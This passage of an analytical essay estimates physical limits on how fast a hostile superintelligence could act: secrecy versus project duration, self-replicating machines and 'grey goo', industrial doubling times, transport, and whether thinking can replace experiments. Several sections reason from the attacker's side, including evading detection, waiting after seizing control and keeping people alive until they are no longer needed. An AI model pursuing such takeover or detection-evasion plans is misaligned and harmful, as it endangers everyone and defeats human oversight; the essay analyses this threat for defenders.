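A commenter on the Observatory's post adds that an AI that had taken control would be in no hurry, since it would have billions of years to carry out any plan. This is partly right, because an attacker who spends the same amount of energy over a longer time needs less power.

Suppose a project needs 2 × 10¹⁹ joules, about 12 days of the world's energy supply. The table shows the power the project needs and the chance that it stays secret if defenders have a fixed 1 or 10 percent chance of discovering it each year.

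| Duration | Power needed | Still secret at 1 percent a year | Still secret at 10 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7,600 gigawatts | 99.9 percent | 99 percent |
| 1 year | 630 gigawatts | 99 percent | 90 percent |
| 10 years | 63 gigawatts | 90 percent | 35 percent |
| 100 years | 6.3 gigawatts | 37 percent | 0.003 percent |
| 1,000 years | 0.6 gigawatts | 0.004 percent | practically zero |

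A thousand-year project could run on a single large power station, but it would almost certainly not stay secret. The fixed chance of discovery is unrealistic, though, because a project that uses 7,600 gigawatts would be impossible to miss. A better model splits the yearly risk of discovery into two parts. One part, a, doesn't depend on the size of the project and covers things like informers and chance inspections. The other part grows with the power P that the project uses. If it grows in proportion to P, the total risk over a time t is

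R = (a + cP)t = at + cE

where E is the total energy and c is a constant. (R is the expected number of discoveries, and the chance of staying secret is e⁻ᴿ.) The second term doesn't depend on t, so going slower doesn't reduce it, and the first term gets worse with time. In this case patience never makes the project safer.

Working more slowly can lower the attacker's risk if large projects are disproportionately easy to notice. Suppose the second part of the risk grows with the square of the power. The total is then at + cE²/t, which is lowest at an intermediate duration, t = E√(c/a). A defender who raises a, for example by protecting informers, pushes the attacker towards a faster and more visible project. Nobody knows the real values of a and c, so the model only illustrates the trade-off.

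One case suggests that large releases of gas would be hard to hide. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that annual emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although no country had reported any new production. Other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Releasing 300 million tonnes over a century would mean three million tonnes a year, more than 200 times that increase. An attacker could avoid that signal by storing the gas for one sudden release, but if 1 percent of each year's production leaked, about 30,000 tonnes a year would still escape. However, the scientists needed several years to notice and confirm the rise, so a quick release might do its damage before anyone had traced the source.

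More time also helps an attacker only when the effects accumulate, as they do with a stockpile or a long-lived gas. Heat and reflecting droplets don't accumulate from year to year, so an attacker who wanted to heat the planet directly would have to keep supplying enormous power. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that after 11 or 12 °C of warming, the regions where most people now live would at times be too hot and humid for the human body to survive. At 0.8 °C for each watt per square metre, that much warming takes about 15 watts per square metre. Producing this heat directly would take 400 times the world's present energy supply.

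Waiting is much less risky for an attacker once it has taken control. Before then, every extra year gives defenders another chance to notice and stop the project. Afterwards, the people who notice may be unable to do anything about it, and the attacker could use the world's existing power stations and factories instead of hiding its own. It might also keep people alive to maintain its machines until it no longer needed them, so it would not have to meet Vermeer's fourth requirement at the start. The commenter's figure of billions of years is probably too high, since astronomers expect the brightening Sun to make the Earth too hot for oceans in roughly a billion years, but that is still far longer than any of these projects would take.

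## How fast can things be grown, built and moved?

An attacker with enough energy and raw material still has to turn them into gas, weapons, organisms or machines, and then deliver the products. These steps begin once the attacker has a working design, so any delay from experiments adds to the total time.

### Diffusion, heat and chemical reactions

Molecules in still water travel by diffusion. Each one collides with its neighbours constantly and sets off in a random direction every time, so most of its movement cancels out. The typical time it takes to get a distance x from its starting point is

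t = x²/(2D)

where D is about 10⁻⁹ square metres per second for a small molecule. Because the time grows with the square of the distance, diffusion is very quick over short distances and hopeless over long ones. A small molecule crosses a bacterium in about half a millisecond. It needs about 14 hours to cross a centimetre of water and 16 years to cross a metre.

Intelligence can't change the law of diffusion, but an engineer can shorten the distance or move the molecules another way. Brewers stir their tanks. The human body keeps nearly every cell within about a tenth of a millimetre of a blood vessel, a distance molecules diffuse across in five seconds. Nerve cells can be a metre long, so they use a protein called kinesin to carry cargo along fibres. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives kinesin's speed as up to 200 steps per second. At 8 nanometres per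 step, it could cover a centimetre in under two hours.

The time heat takes to spread through a solid also grows with the square of the distance. Concrete warms up as it sets, and the engineers of the Hoover Dam calculated that a dam poured in one piece would take more than a century to cool. They cast it in separate blocks, cooled the blocks with cold water piped through them, and finished pouring within two years.

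Chemical reactions are also slow because most collisions between molecules are too weak to start one. The share strong enough is roughly e^(−E/RT), where E is the energy barrier, T is the temperature and R is the gas constant. With a typical barrier of 50 kilojoules per mole, warming a mixture from 20 to 30 °C doubles the speed. More heat would spoil many products, but a catalyst can lower the barrier instead. In 1995 Anna Radzicka and Richard Wolfenden studied a reaction that cells use to make the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Without a catalyst, half the molecules would take 78 million years to react. One molecule of the enzyme that catalyses the reaction converts about 39 molecules per second.

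Slow reactions therefore usually reflect an engineering limit, and a superintelligence might be much better than people at designing catalysts. The physical limit is that an enzyme can't process molecules faster than diffusion brings them to it, and a few natural enzymes already work close to that speed.

Bacteria show how fast all these processes can run together. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) estimates that a bacterium needs at least about 500 seconds to copy itself. Much of that time is probably spent making ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins. Before a cell divides, its ribosomes must make the protein for a second set. Each ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids, and a ribosome adds about 20 per second, so this takes about six minutes. According to Physics Magazine, a model by Kostinski and Reuveni links the speed limit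 on growth to this process, but researchers still don't fully understand the limit. A machine that didn't use ribosomes might be faster.

Thermodynamics doesn't seem to set a minimum copying time either. In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England argued that the faster a replicator copies itself, relative to how fast it breaks down into its original ingredients, the more heat it must give off. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) rejects that link. But building each copy still takes energy, which becomes the deciding limit when there are many copies.

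### Forty doublings

Anything that doubles in a time T grows from a starting mass M₀ to

M = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

after a time t. Growing from 1 kilogram to 10¹² kilograms (a billion tonnes, more than twice the weight of all living people) takes 40 doublings, because 2⁴⁰ is about 10¹². The table shows how long this takes, and the power that the last doubling needs if each kilogram costs 10 megajoules to make.

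| Doubling time | Time for 40 doublings | Power during the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 13 hours | 4,200 terawatts |
| 1 day | 40 days | 58 terawatts |
| 1 month | 3 years and 4 months | 1.9 terawatts |
| 1 year | 40 years | 0.16 terawatts |

Bacteria produce about a ten-thousandth of a gram of new cells per joule, according to *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, so each kilogram takes about 10 megajoules. In the last doubling they would have to make 5 × 10¹¹ kilograms, which would take 5 × 10¹⁸ joules. Over 20 minutes, that is 4,200 terawatts, about 220 times the world's energy supply and 32 times the rate at which all plants store energy.

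The bacteria would run out of power long before that. Even if they could use all the energy plants store, they could keep doubling every 20 minutes only until they weighed about 16 million tonnes, after 34 doublings. From then on, they could add at most 13,000 tonnes per second, and the remaining growth would take 21 hours instead of two. A real culture would stop far sooner for lack of food. All the sugar the world produces in a year contains about 3 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is less than the bacteria would need for their final doubling.

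An organism or machine that could eat anything alive would have much more energy available. Burning all the living matter on Earth would release about 10²³ joules, 20,000 times the energy the last doubling takes. The problem would then be getting rid of the heat.

### Machines that eat the living world

The engineer Eric Drexler warned in 1986 that tiny self-copying machines might spread like pollen and destroy the living world within days, a scenario people came to call "grey goo". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, calculated how fast this could happen. "Ecophagy" means eating an ecosystem.

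His smallest self-copying machine contains about 70 million atoms and needs about 100 seconds to copy itself. He estimates that all living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, 23 percent of it carbon. If the machines consist mostly of carbon, their total mass could reach about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. If growth were never interrupted, a single machine and its descendants would reach that mass in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

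Machines drifting on a wind of 10 metres per second would need three to four weeks to cover the planet from one place, but only about six hours if an attacker released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites. Scarce elements could also slow copying. Early designs need so much sulphur that collecting it might make copying up to 41 times slower, though a better design might use less. These are engineering limits, which a capable attacker could reduce.

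Waste heat is a harder problem. Freitas takes from Drexler an estimate that building a kilogram of such machines would release about 100 megajoules of heat. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer, so the allowed warming sets the shortest possible time for the last doubling:

t = E/(4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

Here E is the heat released in that doubling, R is the Earth's radius, T is its surface temperature, P is the sunlight it absorbs and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant. ε, which Freitas sets at 0.97, measures how well the surface radiates. The table shows his results for machines that release 100 megajoules per kilogram and for machines a thousand times more efficient.

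| Warming of the Earth's surface | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kilogram | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 19 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 92 °C (water boils) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas concludes that machines which warmed the planet by 4 °C would need about 20 months to consume the world's living mass, and that defenders would have plenty of warning. He calls 4 °C roughly the threshold for immediate detection, which seems far too high, because climate scientists measure a year's average temperature to within about 0.1 °C. By his formula, machines that added only 0.2 °C would need about 32 years for their last doubling. Freitas says only that evading thermal monitoring would take "many years". A very slow process would also have to outpace regrowth, which he estimates at 0.4 to 10 percent of the world's living mass each year.

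These times are rough. Freitas counts 100 megajoules of heat for every kilogram of living matter, but he estimates that less than a quarter of that matter would end up in the machines. If heat comes only from the mass they add in the last doubling, the 32 years become less than four. But the 20 months cover only that last doubling, and he puts the whole period in which heat limits growth at about twice as long. Either way, growing without a detectable rise in temperature takes years, unless somebody invents the more efficient machines. Freitas knew of no design that could reach 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, but Drexler had argued that it was possible in theory.

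Freitas's most worrying case is solar-powered machines that float in the air and build copies of themselves from carbon dioxide, water vapour and nitrogen rather than from living things. He calculates that they could copy themselves in about 46 minutes and block all sunlight after two days. If defenders noticed when the sky was 1 percent dimmer, they would have only three and a half hours left. A sensor that could detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final mass would extend this to 14 hours. He proposes launching defensive machines from a million sites to sweep the air with fine nets, but each sweep would take about 24 hours. The defenders could still catch up, because the floating machines would shade one another once they covered the sky, which would slow their growth.

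Freitas also recommends constant infrared monitoring from satellites and a ban on experiments with self-copying machines that can forage on their own. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which he wrote with Ralph Merkle, repeats his conclusion that countermeasures are feasible but would take significant effort. It also records that Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, complained about the idea of such a shield. Joy had already argued in *Wired* that defensive machines might malfunction and attack the living world.

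### Can anyone build a molecular assembler?

These calculations all assume that such machines can exist. Drexler had proposed assemblers, molecular machines that build objects by putting reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. A general assembler could make almost any stable structure, including a copy of itself. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in Scientific American in 2001 that such an assembler would never work.

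He raised two objections. A chemical reaction involves perhaps 5 to 15 atoms in a space about a nanometre wide, and he thought an assembler would have to hold every one of them. Its "fingers" would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold one reactive molecule and press it against the right spot, and the atoms there would rearrange as in any other reaction. He pointed to ribosomes, which build proteins by bringing the right molecules together in sequence. When the two men debated in Chemical & Engineering News in 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said enzymes work in water, and a machine that depended on water could never make steel, copper or a silicon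 crystal. Drexler answered that his machines would work without liquid and move molecules with mechanical arms instead of diffusion.

The main question is whether positioning the reactants precisely is enough to control a wide range of reactions without a liquid. In 2003, researchers in Japan gave Drexler some support by using the sharp tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a crystal and put others in their place, purely by mechanical contact. This shows that a machine can make and break chosen bonds, but theirs was a large laboratory instrument that handled one atom at a time. In 2013, David Leigh's group in Manchester built a molecule that links amino acids in a fixed order. It took about 12 hours to add each one, while a ribosome adds about 20 per second.

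A US National Research Council committee found in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of reactions that molecular assemblers might reach. That still seems a fair judgement. Smalley identified serious design problems with general assemblers but no law of nature that rules them out, and living cells already contain specialised ones. A defender therefore can't treat the absence of general assemblers as a physical limit.

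### How quickly could factories build more factories?

Factories already make the parts for other factories, but they need people to run them. In the Forethought paper *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) ask what would happen if AI removed that need. At first AI systems would direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with present technology the robots and their factories could double about once a year. Eventually molecular machines might double in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base this estimate on how costs fall as production grows and on the growth of living things.

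The world economy doubles about every 15 years, according to economist Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. He adds that the doubling time fell sharply with farming and again with industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* notes that most economists expect AI to raise growth by at most a few percentage points.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) tests the one-year figure with US government data on what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. Binder, a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that machines do all the work and that the economy invests all its output in more capacity. The speed of growth then depends on how long equipment takes to produce as much as was used to make it. For example, a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day replaces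 that energy in ten days. An economy that ran on such panels could grow by at most a tenth per day, so it would need about a week to double. Binder made a similar calculation for all the industries together, using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann, and found that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if he counted construction delays.

This is an upper limit, and Binder expects growth to start more slowly. Today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them, so he thinks total output would at first take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in the next two. He also considers a case where people still have to do one task in 20. Production could then grow about twentyfold before it ran short of workers, since everyone could move to those tasks.

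Another objection, from a commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, is that there is too little oil for an economy ten times larger. Someone replied that this limit applies only to today's production methods, and that industry can already turn gas or coal into oil. Binder, who comments as djbinder, doubts that computer chips would be the bottleneck, because they make up a small share of the equipment, but he says he hasn't investigated this in detail. A forum user who reposted a podcast interview with Binder, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal "very little about its likelihood".

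Living things may also be a poor guide to how fast industry could grow. One proposal on the LessWrong page of *The Industrial Explosion* starts from fruit flies, which can double their total mass every one to three days. A process like metamorphosis would turn material from small creatures that breed this fast into large biological robots, which could build ordinary factories and mines. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that fast-breeding organisms prove that physical things can double quickly, but calls them weak evidence about what AI could build. That criticism seems right, because fruit flies don't have to produce steel, microchips or electricity.

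### What builders achieve today

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), collects figures on how fast robot production is growing.

| Type of robot | Number made in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Human-shaped | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Flying drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
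| Industrial arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

The fastest growth comes from the smallest industries, which can draw parts and workers from the rest of the economy. Their growth rates are weak evidence of how fast an economy could double if it had to make everything itself. Denain and Rivière also warn that most buyers of human-shaped robots want them for research or marketing, not for useful work.

War gives a better idea of what people can do in a hurry. In the Second World War, the growth rate of American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. But the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, while similar projects in Western countries usually take two years or more.

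Denain and Rivière identify precision gears as the part most likely to run out. A human-shaped robot needs 20 to 40 of them, so the entire present supply would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. If demand jumps at the end of 2027 because robots become really useful, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. Their estimate assumes that ordinary human managers run the expansion and leaves out robots that build robots, so a superintelligence might do better.

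### The physical floor for industry

None of these times is a physical limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4*, also by Binder, examines how much faster an economy could grow if engineers designed everything for speed. It focuses on energy because energy would limit growth most in a solar-powered economy.

The second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for making a material from natural ingredients. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, so they have little room to improve. But engineers can also use less material. Today's solar panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for decades, and they take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. Binder sketches a panel that is little more than a plastic film, weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts one year. It would take about ten days to generate the energy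 used to make it, along with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line. If every material were made with the minimum energy, this would fall to about three days.

Building the factories also takes energy, and materials spend time in processing. With both included, Binder's designs could double in 9 to 23 days. The table gives some of the processing times he assumes and the kind of limit behind each.

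| Step | Time | Reason | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining copper or nickel with electricity | 7 days | A stronger current makes the metal grow in spikes | Engineering |
| Smelting aluminium | 1 day | The metal has to pass through a molten bath | Engineering |
| Firing porcelain | 1 day | Heat has to enter and leave the piece | Physical for a given thickness |
| Cooling cast steel | 18 hours | The steel cools in air | Engineering |
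| Laying out solar panels | 1 day | New panels produce nothing until sunrise | Physical |

The design is only a sketch, which Binder developed with an AI model's help. It relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet produces at scale and a battery catalyst tested for only hundreds of hours. He says robots, vehicles and chips need much longer supply chains and might slow the economy more than energy does. Even so, he found no physical limit that would keep the doubling time above a few weeks. He says molecular machines would have the same energy requirements if they had to store power overnight and send it long distances. If they did everything locally, he can't rule out doubling within several days.

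Doubling time matters a great deal to an attacker that starts small. A hidden factory of 10,000 tonnes would need about 17 doublings to grow to a billion tonnes, which takes 17 years if it doubles every year but only nine months if it doubles every 16 days. Growth this fast would need a lot of land for solar panels, though, which satellites could see. A country that grows openly doesn't have this problem, and Binder points out that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

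### Moving things around the world

Materials and weapons also have to travel. The table shows how long it takes to cover 20,000 kilometres, halfway round the Earth, at typical speeds and without stops. The energy figures for ships and aircraft come from freight data in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4*, and the figure for rockets is a rough estimate based on the fuel a modern rocket burns to reach orbit.

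| Transport | Speed | Time | Energy per kilogram carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container ship | 30 km/h | 4 weeks | 0.8 MJ |
| Cargo aircraft | 900 km/h | 22 hours | 130 MJ |
| Rocket at the speed of a low orbit | 28,000 km/h | 42 minutes | about 300 MJ |

The 42 minutes are half the time a satellite would take to circle the Earth just above the surface, if there were no air:

t = π√(R/g)

R is the Earth's radius, 6.37 million metres, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. An object that coasts between opposite points of the globe can't arrive in less than 42 minutes, because if it starts faster, it climbs further from the Earth and takes a longer path. This is a physical limit only for objects that coast. A rocket could arrive sooner by firing its engines to hold itself down, so its limit is set by engineering. At twice orbital speed it would take 21 minutes,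 but it would have to push downwards with three times its own weight the whole way, which is far more than any existing rocket can do.

Intercontinental ballistic missiles already travel at close to orbital speed. They burn their fuel in the first few minutes and then coast, covering 10,000 kilometres in about half an hour. Better engineering could save only a few minutes, so an attacker can't make a missile arrive much sooner except by launching it from nearer the target. Ships are about a thousand times slower than orbital speed and aircraft about thirty times slower, so both have more room to speed up, but going faster takes more energy. Ships carry over 12 billion tonnes of freight a year, while aircraft carry only around 70 million tonnes and would need about 14 years to move a billion.

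An attacker that needs to move large quantities therefore has to build near the target or use ships, which take days or weeks to arrive. Something that can copy itself doesn't need to be moved in bulk, because a tiny amount is enough to start it growing in a new place. A person infected with a new virus can reach almost any large city in the world within a day and a half on ordinary passenger flights.

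## Can thinking replace experiments and waiting?

People usually find a working design by trial and error, and each trial takes as long as the cells, materials or machines in it need. A superintelligence that could predict the results could skip the trials, so a defender couldn't count on the delay.

### What could a mind learn from a falling apple?

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a well-known case for skipping experiments in *That Alien Message*, a short story from 2008. In the story, one star per second becomes 256 times brighter or dimmer, and people on Earth read the changes as bits. The first four million or so bits form a picture. The changes then stop for ten years before a second picture arrives. Earth has thousands of people as brilliant as Einstein, who use the years in between to work out that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space. They guess the laws of motion there, correct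 them when the third picture arrives, and predict the fifth almost exactly.

Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would take Einstein's seriously. In the essay *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist calls this wrong, or at least misleading.

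A superintelligence could think of general relativity, but three frames of video of a falling apple would give it no reason to choose that theory over Newton's. At 30 frames per second, the apple has fallen about two centimetres by the third frame. Near the Earth, the two theories differ by around one part in a billion, which over two centimetres is less than the width of an atom. One pixel of a webcam covers perhaps a millimetre, so the video could not show the difference.

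Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so n bits can at best single out one possibility in 2ⁿ. He argues that human scientists are nowhere near this limit, which is probably true. He also grants that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. A random 128-bit key is correlated only with the data and devices that use it, so thinking about other evidence won't reveal it.

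An attacker with internet access can look up the known laws of physics, so it doesn't need to rediscover them. It is more likely to lack facts about particular things, such as which impurities a piece of silicon contains or which valve a factory replaced last year. Even in the story, people need more than thought to win. They read the aliens' physics papers to learn from experiments they couldn't do themselves, and they trick an alien into mixing vials that arrived in the post.

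### Amodei's limits on what intelligence can do

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a middle position. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than people. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and lists five things that limit the answer:

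- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people slow things down. Amodei notes that a badly behaved AI might ignore these constraints.
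- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Amodei guesses that biology could still move about ten times faster, making 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Scientists could often have made these discoveries much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. More thinking would have helped there, even with little new data.

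Amodei is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in a single year, because animal experiments and the design of new equipment would have to succeed at the first attempt. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if thinking takes up at least 90 percent of the time biology needs today, and a hundredfold speed-up only if it takes up at least 99 percent. Nobody has measured this share, and he describes his forecasts as guesses. These limits may also loosen with time, since he expects intelligence to find ways round many of them, for example by learning from cells in a dish what now takes live animals.

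### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. An error δ₀ in the first measurement becomes δ₀e^(λt) after a time t, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches Δ, it lasts for

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Measuring a chaotic system ten times more precisely extends how far ahead it can be predicted by 2.3/λ, where λ is the exponential rate at which small errors grow. The gain is the same however precise the first measurement was. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an article for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use this to argue that some tasks have a ceiling that even unlimited intelligence can't exceed.

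A pinball machine shows how soon prediction can fail. Suppose a ball bounces off round pins, with its centre 2.5 centimetres from the pin's centre at each bounce, and then travels 5 centimetres to the next pin. If the ball hits a pin a small distance δ to one side of the expected spot, the surface there is tilted by an angle of δ/2.5 relative to the surface at the expected spot, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by twice that angle. Over the next 5 centimetres this adds 4δ to the error, making 5δ in total. The error therefore grows at least fivefold at each bounce, and once it reaches about 2.5 centimetres, nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next pin.

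| Precision of the first measurement | Bounces anyone can predict, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 6 |
| 0.1 nanometres, the width of an atom | 12 |
| The best that quantum mechanics allows for an 80-gram ball | about 22 |

The last row follows from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which prevents anyone from knowing both the ball's position and its speed exactly. This limit is physical, so even a superintelligence couldn't predict the ball's path much further.

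But a pinball player doesn't need to predict 22 bounces, because the flippers can correct the ball's path every few seconds. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous technology writer Gwern, cites John von Neumann's maxim, as paraphrased by the physicist Freeman Dyson, that people will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Chaos hinders an attacker who must plan everything in advance much more than one who can watch and adjust.

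An attacker can also use averages. Heninger and Johnson explain that the average behavior of a simple chaotic system is often predictable. A casino can predict its yearly profit quite well even though it can't predict one spin of the roulette wheel. In more complicated systems, even the averages can change unpredictably.

Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over someone. They say it is still an open question whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. Unpredictability might protect one particular person, but it would protect less against an attacker who approaches thousands of people and needs only a few to cooperate.

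### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

The usual estimate is that weather can be forecast at most about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolating from that rate gave the two-week limit.

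In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested a deeper reason for such a limit. The air contains swirls of every size, and smaller swirls change faster. In the standard theory of turbulence, a swirl half as wide changes in about 63 percent of the time. An error in a tiny swirl spreads to one twice as wide, then to the next, and so on. If the last and slowest of these stages takes five days, all of them together take

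5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) ≈ 13.5 days

The sum stays at 13.5 days even if the error begins in an infinitely small swirl. The logarithmic formula therefore overestimates how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted, because each tenfold improvement in measurement adds less time than the one before. Vonich and Hakim point out that Lorenz's model left out important processes, as he later acknowledged. More complete models give somewhat longer limits, such as 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

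Vonich and Hakim then challenged the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they compared the forecast with the actual weather, calculated how to change the starting state slightly to make the forecast fit better, and repeated this hundreds of times. The error after ten days fell by 86 percent on average. In a smaller set of forecasts with more precise arithmetic, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

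This was done in hindsight, because the method requires data on the later weather. Vonich and Hakim say nobody yet has a way to find such starting states in real time. They still argue that large-scale weather must be predictable for at least that long, or no starting state could have produced such accurate results.

Vonich and Hakim have since become less sure. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting states unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the later weather. Adding 90,112 adjustable numbers, about 0.2 percent of the model's size, cut the ten-day error by the same 86 percent. So a good fit in hindsight doesn't show that errors in the starting state caused the original forecast to fail.

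The two researchers also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and a second model, Pangu-Weather. These changes cut GraphCast's error by 31 percent instead of 79, so much of the original gain had probably come from compensating for GraphCast's own mistakes. They now say they are uncertain whether their earlier result is evidence for a longer limit.

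AI weather models may also be more predictable than the weather. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that tiny errors in these models don't show the rapid early growth that Lorenz described. The models learn from data that leave out small, fast air movements, so they learn the average effect of these movements but not the errors that grow from them. Pangu-Weather's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days when it moved forward 24 hours at a time. A version that moved forward one hour at a time behaved more like the real atmosphere but was useful for only two days. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four newer AI models also reproduce the rapid early growth of tiny errors poorly.

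The two-week limit therefore still stands as a rough guide. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues also describe an estimated limit that was far off. Earlier researchers calculated that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, but today's AI models do it with about 40. The researchers had assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today, and neural networks use the same data in a better way.

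### Why exact chemistry is out of reach

An attacker who wanted to design a new material or molecule without making it would have to predict how its electrons behave. Erwin Schrödinger published the equation for this in 1926. It is hard to solve because all the electrons repel one another, so nobody can treat them one at a time.

Suppose a computer describes space by a grid with 10 points in each direction, 1,000 in total. Describing one electron then takes 1,000 numbers, one for each place it could be. Two electrons take a million, one for each pair of places, and N electrons take 1,000ᴺ. The 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many of these numbers are repeats because electrons are identical, but more than 10⁵⁰ are distinct, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth.

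With this method, each extra electron makes the task 1,000 times larger, so a computer a trillion times faster could handle only four more electrons.

Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, works mainly with the average density of electrons at each point, so the same grid needs only 1,000 numbers for any number of electrons, but physicists have to guess one term in the equation. With a simple guess, the running time for N electrons grows roughly as N³. The running time of a more accurate method, called GW, grows as N⁴. If the simple method takes one minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes, the times grow as follows.

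| Electrons | Simple method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The band gap is the range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can use. The simple method often gives half the true value or less. Even a careful version of the slower method, GW, was off by 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide in a 2006 comparison with measurements.

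These difficulties count against any plan to design complicated molecular machines purely by calculation. An attacker would have to predict how a machine of thousands of atoms behaves, when physicists can't yet guarantee 1 percent accuracy for one property of a simple crystal. A more intelligent attacker might find a better approximation, but no law guarantees that an accurate and fast one exists. Gwern quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who similarly points out that computational chemistry is still hard, even though the computing power a dollar buys has grown trillions of times since the field began in the 1950s.

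### Does an attacker need exact answers?

Gwern replies that an answer close to the best one is usually enough, as it was for Helsgaun's round trip through Sweden. Chess and Go are very hard to solve exactly, yet computers beat the best human players at both. Programs that solve 3-SAT problems routinely handle practical cases with millions of variables. Approximate answers in chemistry also take far less computation than exact ones.

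A quantum computer might avoid the exponential growth in computing resources. It can hold the state of an electron on a grid of 1,000 points in 10 quantum bits, so the 28 electrons of the salt example would need about 280, plus some working space. Gwern suggests that a few hundred quantum bits might be enough for useful simulations. Those bits would have to be error-corrected, and theorists expect some materials to be hard to simulate even on quantum computers.

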